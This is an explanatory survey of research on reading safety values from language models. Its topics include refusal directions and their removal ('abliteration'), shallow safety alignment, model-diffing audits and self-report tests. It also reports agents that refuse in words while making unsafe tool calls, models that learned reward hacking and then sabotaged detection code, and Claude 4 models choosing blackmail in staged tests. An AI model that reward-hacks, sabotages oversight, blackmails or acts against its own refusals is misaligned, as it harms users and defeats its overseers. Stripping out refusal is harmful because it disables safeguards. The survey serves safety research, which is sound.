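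Another kind of false pass is specific to safety. A direction that makes a model more likely to say "I'm sorry" would increase refusals of harmful requests, as a direction that represents harm might. To tell the two apart, the researcher also has to predict the effect on harmless requests.

A model can fail the test and still have the concept. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a concept can be present in the activations in a form that difference-in-means steering does not affect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences between the two examples in each pair point the same way across pairs.

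A direction can pass the probe test but fail the steering test. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found could classify statements in every domain they tried, but steering along it slightly weakened a model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Steering along most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened that preference.

A model can also keep refusing after researchers remove the direction they associate with refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned a Llama model on three ordinary tasks in sequence while mixing in safety examples. They then extracted the model's refusal direction and removed it, but the model still refused most of the harmful requests it had refused before. Anyone who treated that direction as the model's safety value would have wrongly expected the refusals to stop.

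### Comparing the model before and after training

Model diffing tests whether an auditor can work out what training taught a model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and trained versions of a model on ordinary web text. At each position, it calculates how much training raised the score of each possible next token, then lists the tokens that most often show the largest increases. An AI auditor sees the list, questions both versions and guesses what the training was about. A second AI system grades the guess from 1 to 5.

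A good grade shows that training left a trace an auditor can interpret, but the trace may come from the topic or format of the data. Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on documents containing false claims about baking cakes and commenting code. It recovered groups of tokens for both subjects, plus a third group almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. An auditor who correctly guesses that a safety dataset was about weapons hasn't shown that the model learned to avoid harm. Unrelated training data can also weaken the traces that other methods detect by comparing activations instead of outputs.

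*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 held-out prompts to score each guess about how two models differ. Frequency is the share of prompts where the guessed difference appears in the models' replies. Accuracy is the share of those cases where the guess names the right model. The guess that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%.

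Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female. They detected that its replies were shorter and less detailed, which was true but was a side effect of the training. The assumption never appeared openly in the replies they compared, so no method limited to those replies could have found it.

The form of the training data may also affect how easily auditors succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours. An AI auditor investigated each one without access to the original model for comparison. The auditor made ten guesses per investigation and passed if any was right, so lucky passes were more likely than with a single guess. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

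It succeeded with that tool more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and much less often on models trained on example conversations. But each behaviour had 40,000 documents and only 3,000 conversations, so the difference in quantity may explain some of the gap.

### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can also ask a model how often it would do something in various circumstances, measure how often it does, and calculate the correlation. A correlation of 1 means the answers track the behaviour perfectly, and 0 means they don't track it at all. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. The average correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions.

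Even the higher figure was not evidence of self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average measured behaviour of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. A model can therefore falsely pass the test by describing how AI assistants usually behave. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

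Results look better for dispositions deliberately trained into a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, from the 2025 paper *Tell me about yourself*, in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), broadly misaligned models described themselves as more harmful, and their self-descriptions changed back after corrective training. The effect was weaker in models misaligned through training on code.

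These findings can both be right, because reporting one large change produced by training may be much easier than predicting how behaviour varies across situations.

Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes fine-tuned models state what they have learned. It worked much less well on behaviours the model already had when the researchers trained the add-on, with success rates of 8% and 10%. A developer who used it to check for values acquired before safety fine-tuning could therefore miss most of them.

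### Predicting the model's choices

The fifth test comes closest to the definition of a legible value because it measures whether an outsider can use the value to predict behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-round procedure. In the first round, a predictor receives a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts how the model will answer the new one. In the second, the predictor also receives an explanation of the first answer. The explanation is useful if it improves the predictions. To test a value, a researcher could replace the explanation with a statement such as "this model refuses requests that would injure someone". The statement's score would be the gain in accuracy, for example 8 percentage points if accuracy rose from 70% to 78%.

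Without the first round, a predictor could pass using general knowledge of AI assistants. The predictors are often language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation.

Studies disagree about whether models' own explanations help predict their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they did, using frontier models and questions from seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two models did not help any of five predictors with unusual behaviour and mistakes. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, weak predictors improved but strong ones got worse. The new explanations were specific and confident, but often wrong.

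A predictor can also pass because the new situations are too similar to the old ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted rankings to their choices. The rankings predicted held-out choices 94% of the time on average. But those choices had the same format as the ones used for fitting, and the paper's title suggests that such preferences need not motivate behaviour elsewhere.

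### One model, different verdicts

A model can follow a simple rule that it cannot state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a Llama model on recipes that replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. The prompts never mentioned the rule. The model's ingredient lists omitted all five ingredients for 4% of unseen dishes before training and about 90% after. An outsider who knew the rule could therefore have predicted most of the lists.

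Agarwal then asked the model which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid. It named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Reinforcement learning produced similar avoidance, but the model named even fewer ingredients, an average of 0.07. Adding 20 examples in which the model correctly described its own rule did not help.

Agarwal also fitted probes to predict which ingredients the model would leave out of each dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points better than guessing from how often each ingredient was missing. But garlic was missing in only 19% of the cases used for this test, which is hard to reconcile with a model that avoids all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. The probe result may therefore be weak evidence about the trained rule. The self-report result is clearer. A developer who relied on the model's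 own list would have concluded that the model had hardly any rule.

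## Varying the wording of refusals

If the refusals in a dataset all open with "I'm sorry", a developer can easily broaden the dataset by rewording them. Research on how this changes a model internally has focused on the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses. Work in 2024 suggested that one such direction could summarise refusal in a wide range of models. Later studies found that it misses much of how models refuse, and that it matters less in models trained on refusals with different wording.

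### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the tokens just before the reply, and kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal.

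Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". A reply can omit these phrases and still not help with the request, so they also had a separate model judge whether each reply was harmful. Removing the refusal direction changed both scores.

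The effect depended on the model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B complied with 80% after the removal when it had no system prompt, but with only 23% when it had its default one, which includes safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (75% without it and 79% with it). So even in the original study, one direction did not account for all of a model's refusals in every context.

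### Several directions, and a separate one for harm

Subtracting averages produces one direction per layer and position, even if there are others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for any direction that strengthened refusal when added and weakened it when removed, with little effect on replies to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions. A cone here is every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular directions. The cone made from (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, includes (1, 1), (3, 1) and every other direction between the two. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions in a cone were ineffective as the number of dimensions grew.

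Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, later layers represented a perpendicular one less strongly. They therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction left the other equally strong at every layer, and found several such directions. In a small Gemma model, removing four of these directions together reduced refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

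These results show that several directions can control refusal when a researcher intervenes on them, but not that the model normally uses them all. The search also used the same target replies for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

The original direction may also mix the judgement that a request is harmful with the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. By the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the instruction, they resembled those for other answered requests. The activations seem to encode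 the judgement of harm at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model whether the request could cause harm and having it answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

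In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by eliciting refusal words directly. The researcher left open whether models represent the act of declining or only the words for it. According to the same discussion, harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent across them.

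*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model can still recognize harm after it has begun to reply. The researchers took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through replies. The later these markers appeared in a reply, the more clearly the activations at them separated harmful from harmless cases.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. They used the cosine between directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

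They built a reference direction from 11,872 harmful requests a model had refused and 8,048 harmless ones it had answered. Directions computed the same way from only 32 requests of each kind had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference, although a table in the paper gives 0.92. When they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones the model had refused, the cosine was about 0.10, so the direction for refusals of harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the one for refusals of harmful requests.

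Other comparisons in the paper are less clear-cut. The two cosines were 0.70 and 0.39 against a reference built from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. A direction based on 23 mistaken refusals from XSTest had a cosine of only 0.15 with directions based on mistaken refusals from the larger collection, but 0.53 with directions based on refusals of harmful requests. This inconsistency among mistaken refusals may partly explain the low cosine of 0.10.

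Joad and colleagues also computed directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including requests that are incomplete or that assume the model has a body. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests had one of only 0.13. Yet steering along nearly any of the directions made three models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The style of refusal differed, with some directions leading a model to say that it was not human and others leading it to cite the law.

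Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since directions can't differ much in how often they cause refusal once a model refuses nearly every request. But the researchers also found that the directions share parts. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 16,384 features in each layer they examined, about 5% were among the 1,000 most associated with refusal for all 11 kinds of request. The rest of the associated features belonged to particular subjects or styles.

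Further training can change how these directions relate to each other. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that the model is more likely to refuse when it recognises harm.

### Training that stops at the opening words

Chat models often begin their refusals with nearly the same words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

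The same paper shows that such an opening can prevent most harmful replies even without safety training. When the researchers made the base versions of the two models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

To see whether safety training relies on this shortcut, the researchers compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position in a harmful reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

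*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) ln[*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to token *t*. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the first position. The chat model gives "I" 95% and "Sure" 5%, and the base model gives the reverse. The divergence is then 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or about 2.65. If both models give the same probabilities at the fiftieth position, the divergence there is 0. In the real models it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

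The paper gives an explanation for each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write demonstrations don't naturally write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would come after one.

As a remedy, the researchers added examples that begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. These examples vary where the refusal comes in the reply, and training on them made the model differ from the base model at later positions too. The model was also often harder to push into harmful replies.

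*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated on the first few tokens. Its method keeps the change near the start but replaces the stock opening with a written assessment of the request, followed by a decision that governs the rest of the reply. This training produces differences that spread across the assessment and peak around the decision.

### How a repeated first word concentrates the change

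The shared opening may also explain why refusal has such a dominant direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) starts from the error signal for the first token of a refusal.

In the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, *w*. The model scores a token by projecting its activation onto *w*, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the first token of the desired refusal is *r*, the loss is −ln *p*(*r*). The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the activation changes, is

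*g* = Σ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) − *w*(*r*).

The sum is the average of all the tokens' lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training reduces the loss by moving the opposite way, towards the desired token's list and away from the lists of the tokens the model currently expects.

For example, in an invented vocabulary of three tokens, "Sorry" has the list (2, 0), "No" has (0, 2) and "Sure" has (−1, −1). For some harmful request, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, so the weighted average of the lists is (−0.6, −0.6). The push on the activation is (2, 0) − (−0.6, −0.6) = (2.6, 0.6) if the desired refusal begins with "Sorry", and (0.6, 2.6) if it begins with "No".

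If every refusal in a dataset begins with "Sorry", training pushes the model's first-word prediction in nearly the same way for all requests where that prediction is similar, whatever the requests are about. If half of the refusals begin with "No" instead, training pushes the prediction in two different ways, though both make "Sure" less likely.

Training changes a model's activations indirectly, through its weights, so Labunets measured how the activations changed. He used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, and took one tiny training step at a time on individual prompts. In a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. But the main axis of the changes had an average cosine of only 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first token only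 partly explained that direction.

Labunets also looked for the direction at successive stages of the model's training. The base version rarely refused, and removing the difference in means had almost no effect. The direction first controlled refusal after supervised fine-tuning. This may not hold for every model, since Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused fairly often.

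### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of changes is, Labunets uses stable rank. Put one vector (a list of numbers, such as the push on one activation) in each row of a table *M*. Its stable rank is

sr(*M*) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

Here σ₁² is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths along the line that makes this sum largest. σ₂² is the largest such sum along a line perpendicular to the first, and so on. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and *k* if they spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions.

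For one push of each kind from the example, (2.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 2.6), the total squared length is 14.24. The best line, along (1, 1), captures 10.24 of it, so the stable rank is 14.24 / 10.24, or about 1.39.

Labunets proves a simple formula for the variety of the openings themselves. Represent each refusal by a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. Rows with the same first token are identical, and rows with different ones are perpendicular. The squared values σ² are then just the number of times each opening occurs. They add up to the number of refusals, *N*, so

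sr = *N* / (number of refusals with the most common opening).

| First tokens in 80 refusals | Uses of the most common one | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by all | 80 | 80/80 = 1 |
| One used 60 times, others in the remaining 20 | 60 | 80/60 = 1.33 |
| Two, used 40 times each | 40 | 80/40 = 2 |
| Sixteen, used 5 times each | 5 | 80/5 = 16 |

Only the most common opening affects the stable rank. In the second row, the stable rank would still be 1.33 if the remaining 20 refusals all began differently. By this measure, a developer gains little from adding rare phrasings to a dataset where one opening dominates.

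The formula counts first tokens, and different phrases can start with the same one. "I cannot" and "I apologize" both normally begin with the token "I". At least 96.1% of Llama 2's refusals in the earlier test would therefore share a first token, so their stable rank would be at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

The pushes on the model vary less than the openings that produce them. In the invented example, the two openings have a stable rank of 2, but their pushes have a stable rank of only 1.39, because both lead away from "Sure". Labunets found something similar when he kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and changed only the refusals. As he increased the number of openings from 1 to 16, the stable rank of the gradients in the last layer rose but soon levelled off. It was about twice as high in a middle layer.

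### Fine-tuning with one to sixteen openings

Labunets then trained OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it had previously answered. In separate runs, the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each about equally common. The models took different numbers of steps to learn to refuse, so he compared the first saved version of each that refused at least 60% of the questions.

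With more openings, the activations on refused questions differed from those on ordinary questions in more varied ways, as measured by stable rank. Removing the difference in means also reduced refusals less. When Labunets followed two of the runs throughout training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

If the rates refer to the 40 training questions, those drops are 22 and 15 questions. A difference of seven questions between two runs of one small model is weak evidence for a general rule, although the trend across all five settings supports the rule. The drop was large only during a short stretch of training, so the result also depends on when one measures it.

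The design isolates the effect of openings well because the questions stayed the same and little else in the refusals changed, but this also means it doesn't test the effect of varying the rest of a refusal. The derivation covers only the first token's loss in supervised fine-tuning, so it may not carry over to preference training or reinforcement learning. Labunets estimated each direction on the same questions he tested it on. He also removed only one direction at a time, and a model with a higher stable rank might depend on a handful of directions that would still summarise its refusals well.

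Chemistry questions are also harmless, so these models learned to refuse a subject. Nothing in the experiment required them to recognise harm.

In another test, Labunets left the model unchanged and chose groups of 80 harmful prompts. In an existing dataset, the refusals for each group began with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Groups with more openings again had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction affected them slightly less. But the prompts differed between groups, so their subjects may have varied along with the openings. The model's own refusals of these prompts began in far fewer ways than the dataset's, so counting the openings in a dataset can overstate the variety in a model's behaviour.

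### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* by changing the whole reply. They had GPT-4o answer 4,289 harmful prompts with a neutral description of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. A reply about faking email addresses, for example, opens by explaining what email spoofing is. They fine-tuned three chat models on a mix of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, and measured how often each model refused 550 harmful questions before and after they removed its main refusal direction.

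| Model | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | Coherent replies after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

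The retrained models kept refusing more than 90% of the time, while the original models' refusal rates fell to between 14% and 21%. Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only about one point.

Removing the refusal direction damaged the retrained models' other abilities more than it had damaged those of the original models. The smaller Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 54.4, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other functions. If so, the direction had also become a worse summary of refusal, because it represented other things too.

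They attribute the sturdier refusals to the retrained models keeping harmful and harmless prompts further apart. They measured the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and removal did reduce this distance by less in the retrained models. But the explanation doesn't fit Llama 2. After removal, the distance was smaller in the retrained version (61.0) than in the original (83.3), yet the retrained version refused far more often.

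It is hard to tell which feature of the new refusals caused the improvement. Each opens with its own topic, so their openings vary, which should spread out the change if Labunets is right. But they are also longer, give reasons, and put the refusal in the middle. The main comparison is with the original models, which had no extra training, so some of the improvement might have come from training on 4,289 more safety examples of any kind. One model also wrote all the replies to the same three-part plan, so their format varies little even though their openings differ.

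The position of the refusal could also have affected the measurement. The direction is computed from activations just before the reply, which in an ordinary model come right before "I'm sorry". A retrained model first describes the topic and refuses several sentences later, so this direction may have little influence on the decision to refuse, even if some other single direction controls it.

Kim and Kim tested position separately by moving only the stock refusal statement and keeping the request and the reason as similar as possible. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest when trained with the statement first, and 60% when trained with it last. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%, so moving the statement made the model better at distinguishing harm from alarming words. These measurements come from the model's replies.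 They are evidence about what the model learned to do, but not about how easily one could read that from a direction.

Together, the two removal studies make it likely that more varied refusals are harder to remove and harder to capture with a single direction. The evidence that varied openings alone have this effect comes from one small model, and the replies that provide evidence for a large effect differed in several ways at once.

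### A value or a habit of phrasing

If the single direction in the model's activations represented a value, varying the wording of refusals makes that value harder to detect by changing one direction, but little is lost if the direction represented only a habit of phrasing.

There is good reason to think the refusal direction reflects a habit of refusing. Labunets traces much of the direction to the first token of the refusals. Steering along it makes models refuse to give yoga advice, but in experiments by Zhao and colleagues it generally did not change whether the models judged a request harmful. If so, uniform refusals produce a direction that is easy to find because they teach something so simple. An outsider who found it could confirm that a model has learned to refuse, but could not tell which requests the model considers harmful.

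The harmfulness scores of Arditi and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects more than the wording of refusals. Removing it changed the substance of the replies as well as the apologies, for many kinds of harm.

The cosines from Joad and colleagues are also evidence against a pure habit. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for harm and one for refusing. Refused harmful requests are at (1, 1), answered harmless ones at (0, 0) and mistakenly refused harmless ones at (0, 1). The usual refusal direction is then (1, 1), the direction for mistaken refusals is (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. The cosine would fall to the measured 0.10 if the refused harmful requests were instead at about (10, 1), which would make the usual direction almost entirely about harm.

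That picture is too simple. It implies that refused and answered harmful requests differ only in the second number, so the direction between them should exactly match the one for mistaken refusals. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.28 between the two directions, where an exact match would be 1. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that mistakenly refused requests resemble other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The two studies used different models and measures of similarity.

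The direction probably acts as a switch for refusal that usually turns on when the model judges a request harmful, though other things can turn it on too. Reading it can show that a model is about to refuse, but predicting which unfamiliar requests the model will refuse requires knowing what turns the switch on. The separate harmfulness direction is a more promising place to look for that.

Neither removal study tested whether varied wording makes harmfulness easier to read from a model's activations. The closest evidence comes from Abu Shairah and colleagues, who measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Before any removal, this distance was smaller in all three retrained models than in the originals. It fell from 112.0 to 74.6 in Llama 2 but only from 76.3 to 75.0 in the smaller Qwen model. A smaller distance does not necessarily make a probe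 less accurate, because accuracy also depends on how widely the activations scatter around each average. A more direct test would be to fit a probe at the end of the user's instruction and evaluate it on unfamiliar requests.

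## Varying the situations in training

Even if a developer rewords every refusal in a dataset, they may all still occur in one kind of situation, where a user types a request and the model replies in text. Many models now also work as agents, with tools that do things such as send money or fetch a web page. The developer describes the tools to the model, which can respond with a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. An agent can therefore refuse a transfer in its text and still call the tool that sends the money.

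Chat examples alone don't determine how a model will respond to harmful requests when it has tools. A model that refuses every harmful request and one that refuses them only in chats give the same replies to every chat example. They can behave differently when someone adds tools, much as the possible goals in CoinRun led to different behavior when the coin moved.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

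In *Mind the GAP*, which measured only behaviour, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. They still counted 219 such cases when system prompts stressed safety.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) measured both behaviour and representation. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each one in plain chat and again with tools available. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example if a call asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. They also computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. When a request led to an unsafe call, they reset the activation's position along that direction to its value for the same request in plain chat.

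| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the chat value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Command R looks safest in the middle column partly because it tends not to use tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

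Adding tools lowered the position along the refusal direction in four of the five models, and a lower position predicted an unsafe call in all five, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the position to its value in chat reduced unsafe calls usually by stopping the model from calling any tool, and at least 80% of the calls that models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model calls tools much more than it affects the safety of those calls.

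It is also doubtful that this was a refusal direction in every model, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat. The prompts with tools were worded differently from the chat prompts, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

Neither study changed what the models were trained on, but Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did in *Before Retrieval Begins*. Their results are evidence that chat data can teach safe tool use. They fine-tuned seven small models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless instructions, with no tool calls in the data. Three of the models then became 20, 55 and 62 percentage points less likely to fetch a web page for a harmful request, while still fetching pages for about 95% or more of the harmless ones. The other four runs are hard to interpret because the training also damaged ordinary tool use. For instance, one model got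 stuck repeating tool-call tokens, and two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests.

This test measured behaviour, with a single run per model. In a separate test of representation, Nawal and colleagues steered the original models along a refusal direction computed from text. Compared with steering along a random direction, this cut tool calls by 71 points in one model and raised them by 12 in another, so the link between refusing in words and withholding a tool call varies a lot between models.

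*SIGMA* (2026) also found that training models only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas improved their behaviour in tests where they acted as agents over many turns. The content of the training chats may therefore matter as much as their lack of tools.

Theory gives a reason to expect safety to carry over to new tasks less well than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it can be more complex than that between the task and any way of doing it. For example, the same command can delete a temporary file or a client's only records, so an agent that has learned the command still has to learn when to use it. The paper supports this argument with experiments and concludes that more safety training on a subset of tasks will not be enough.

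### A model that learned to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) most directly compares chat-only safety training with broader training. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For instance, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests can fail.

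The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of such tricks, either through synthetic documents or in a prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded. When it worked as a coding agent on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

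They then gave the model ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones, a pattern they called context-dependent misalignment. A developer who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Three remedies were effective: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety prompts more diverse, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't associate cheating with being a bad assistant. This reduced misalignment by 75–90% even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time.

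Diversifying the safety data requires the developer to guess which situations to include. The other two remedies avoid this practical problem by changing what the model learns from the coding tasks. The diverse prompts may have worked because variety taught the model something general, or because some of the added prompts were closer to the agentic tests. The study measured behaviour, including the model's written reasoning, so it can't show whether a broader value had formed inside the model.

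*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a result of this kind to challenge the common assumption that good behaviour learned in training will persist when a developer connects the model to tools and other software. The paper adds that it is unknown how large the gap between chat and agentic behaviour usually is.

Later work found that other remedies were also less effective under some conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and further trained them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That rate is low, but it was about ten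 times the rate without the coding prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Inoculation could also leave misalignment that depended on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. When they tested the model on other subjects with the same system prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured only behaviour. They didn't include safety data that varied the situation, so broader data might also leave a trigger in some setting the data didn't cover.

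### Tools that the task does not need

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its reinforcement-learning environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why those models sometimes chose blackmail in staged agentic scenarios. In their view, a model with no relevant safety training falls back on its pretraining, treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

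To test the effect of variety, the researchers took a model at an early stage of training and trained it with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. The basic environments already covered many topics. In most of them, a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), with a short system prompt or none. The altered versions added the unused tools and more varied system prompts described earlier, but still always included a human user.

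Kutasov and colleagues measured progress with honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Mixing in the altered environments made scores improve faster during training, an effect they call small but significant. Their introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, but they use the more cautious wording when they report the comparison.

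It is surprising that adding unused tools could help, since none of the training examples had the model acting on its own. One explanation is that the added tools break the link between refusing and the plain chat format, so the model can no longer rely on a rule that applies only in plain chats. But the comparison also changed the system prompts. Some of the new prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request, and learning to see through such excuses could have produced the improvement without any tools. Testing each change separately would settle this. The study measured only behaviour, so it is also unknown whether the altered environments made harm easier to read from the model's activations.

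### Asking a model to point

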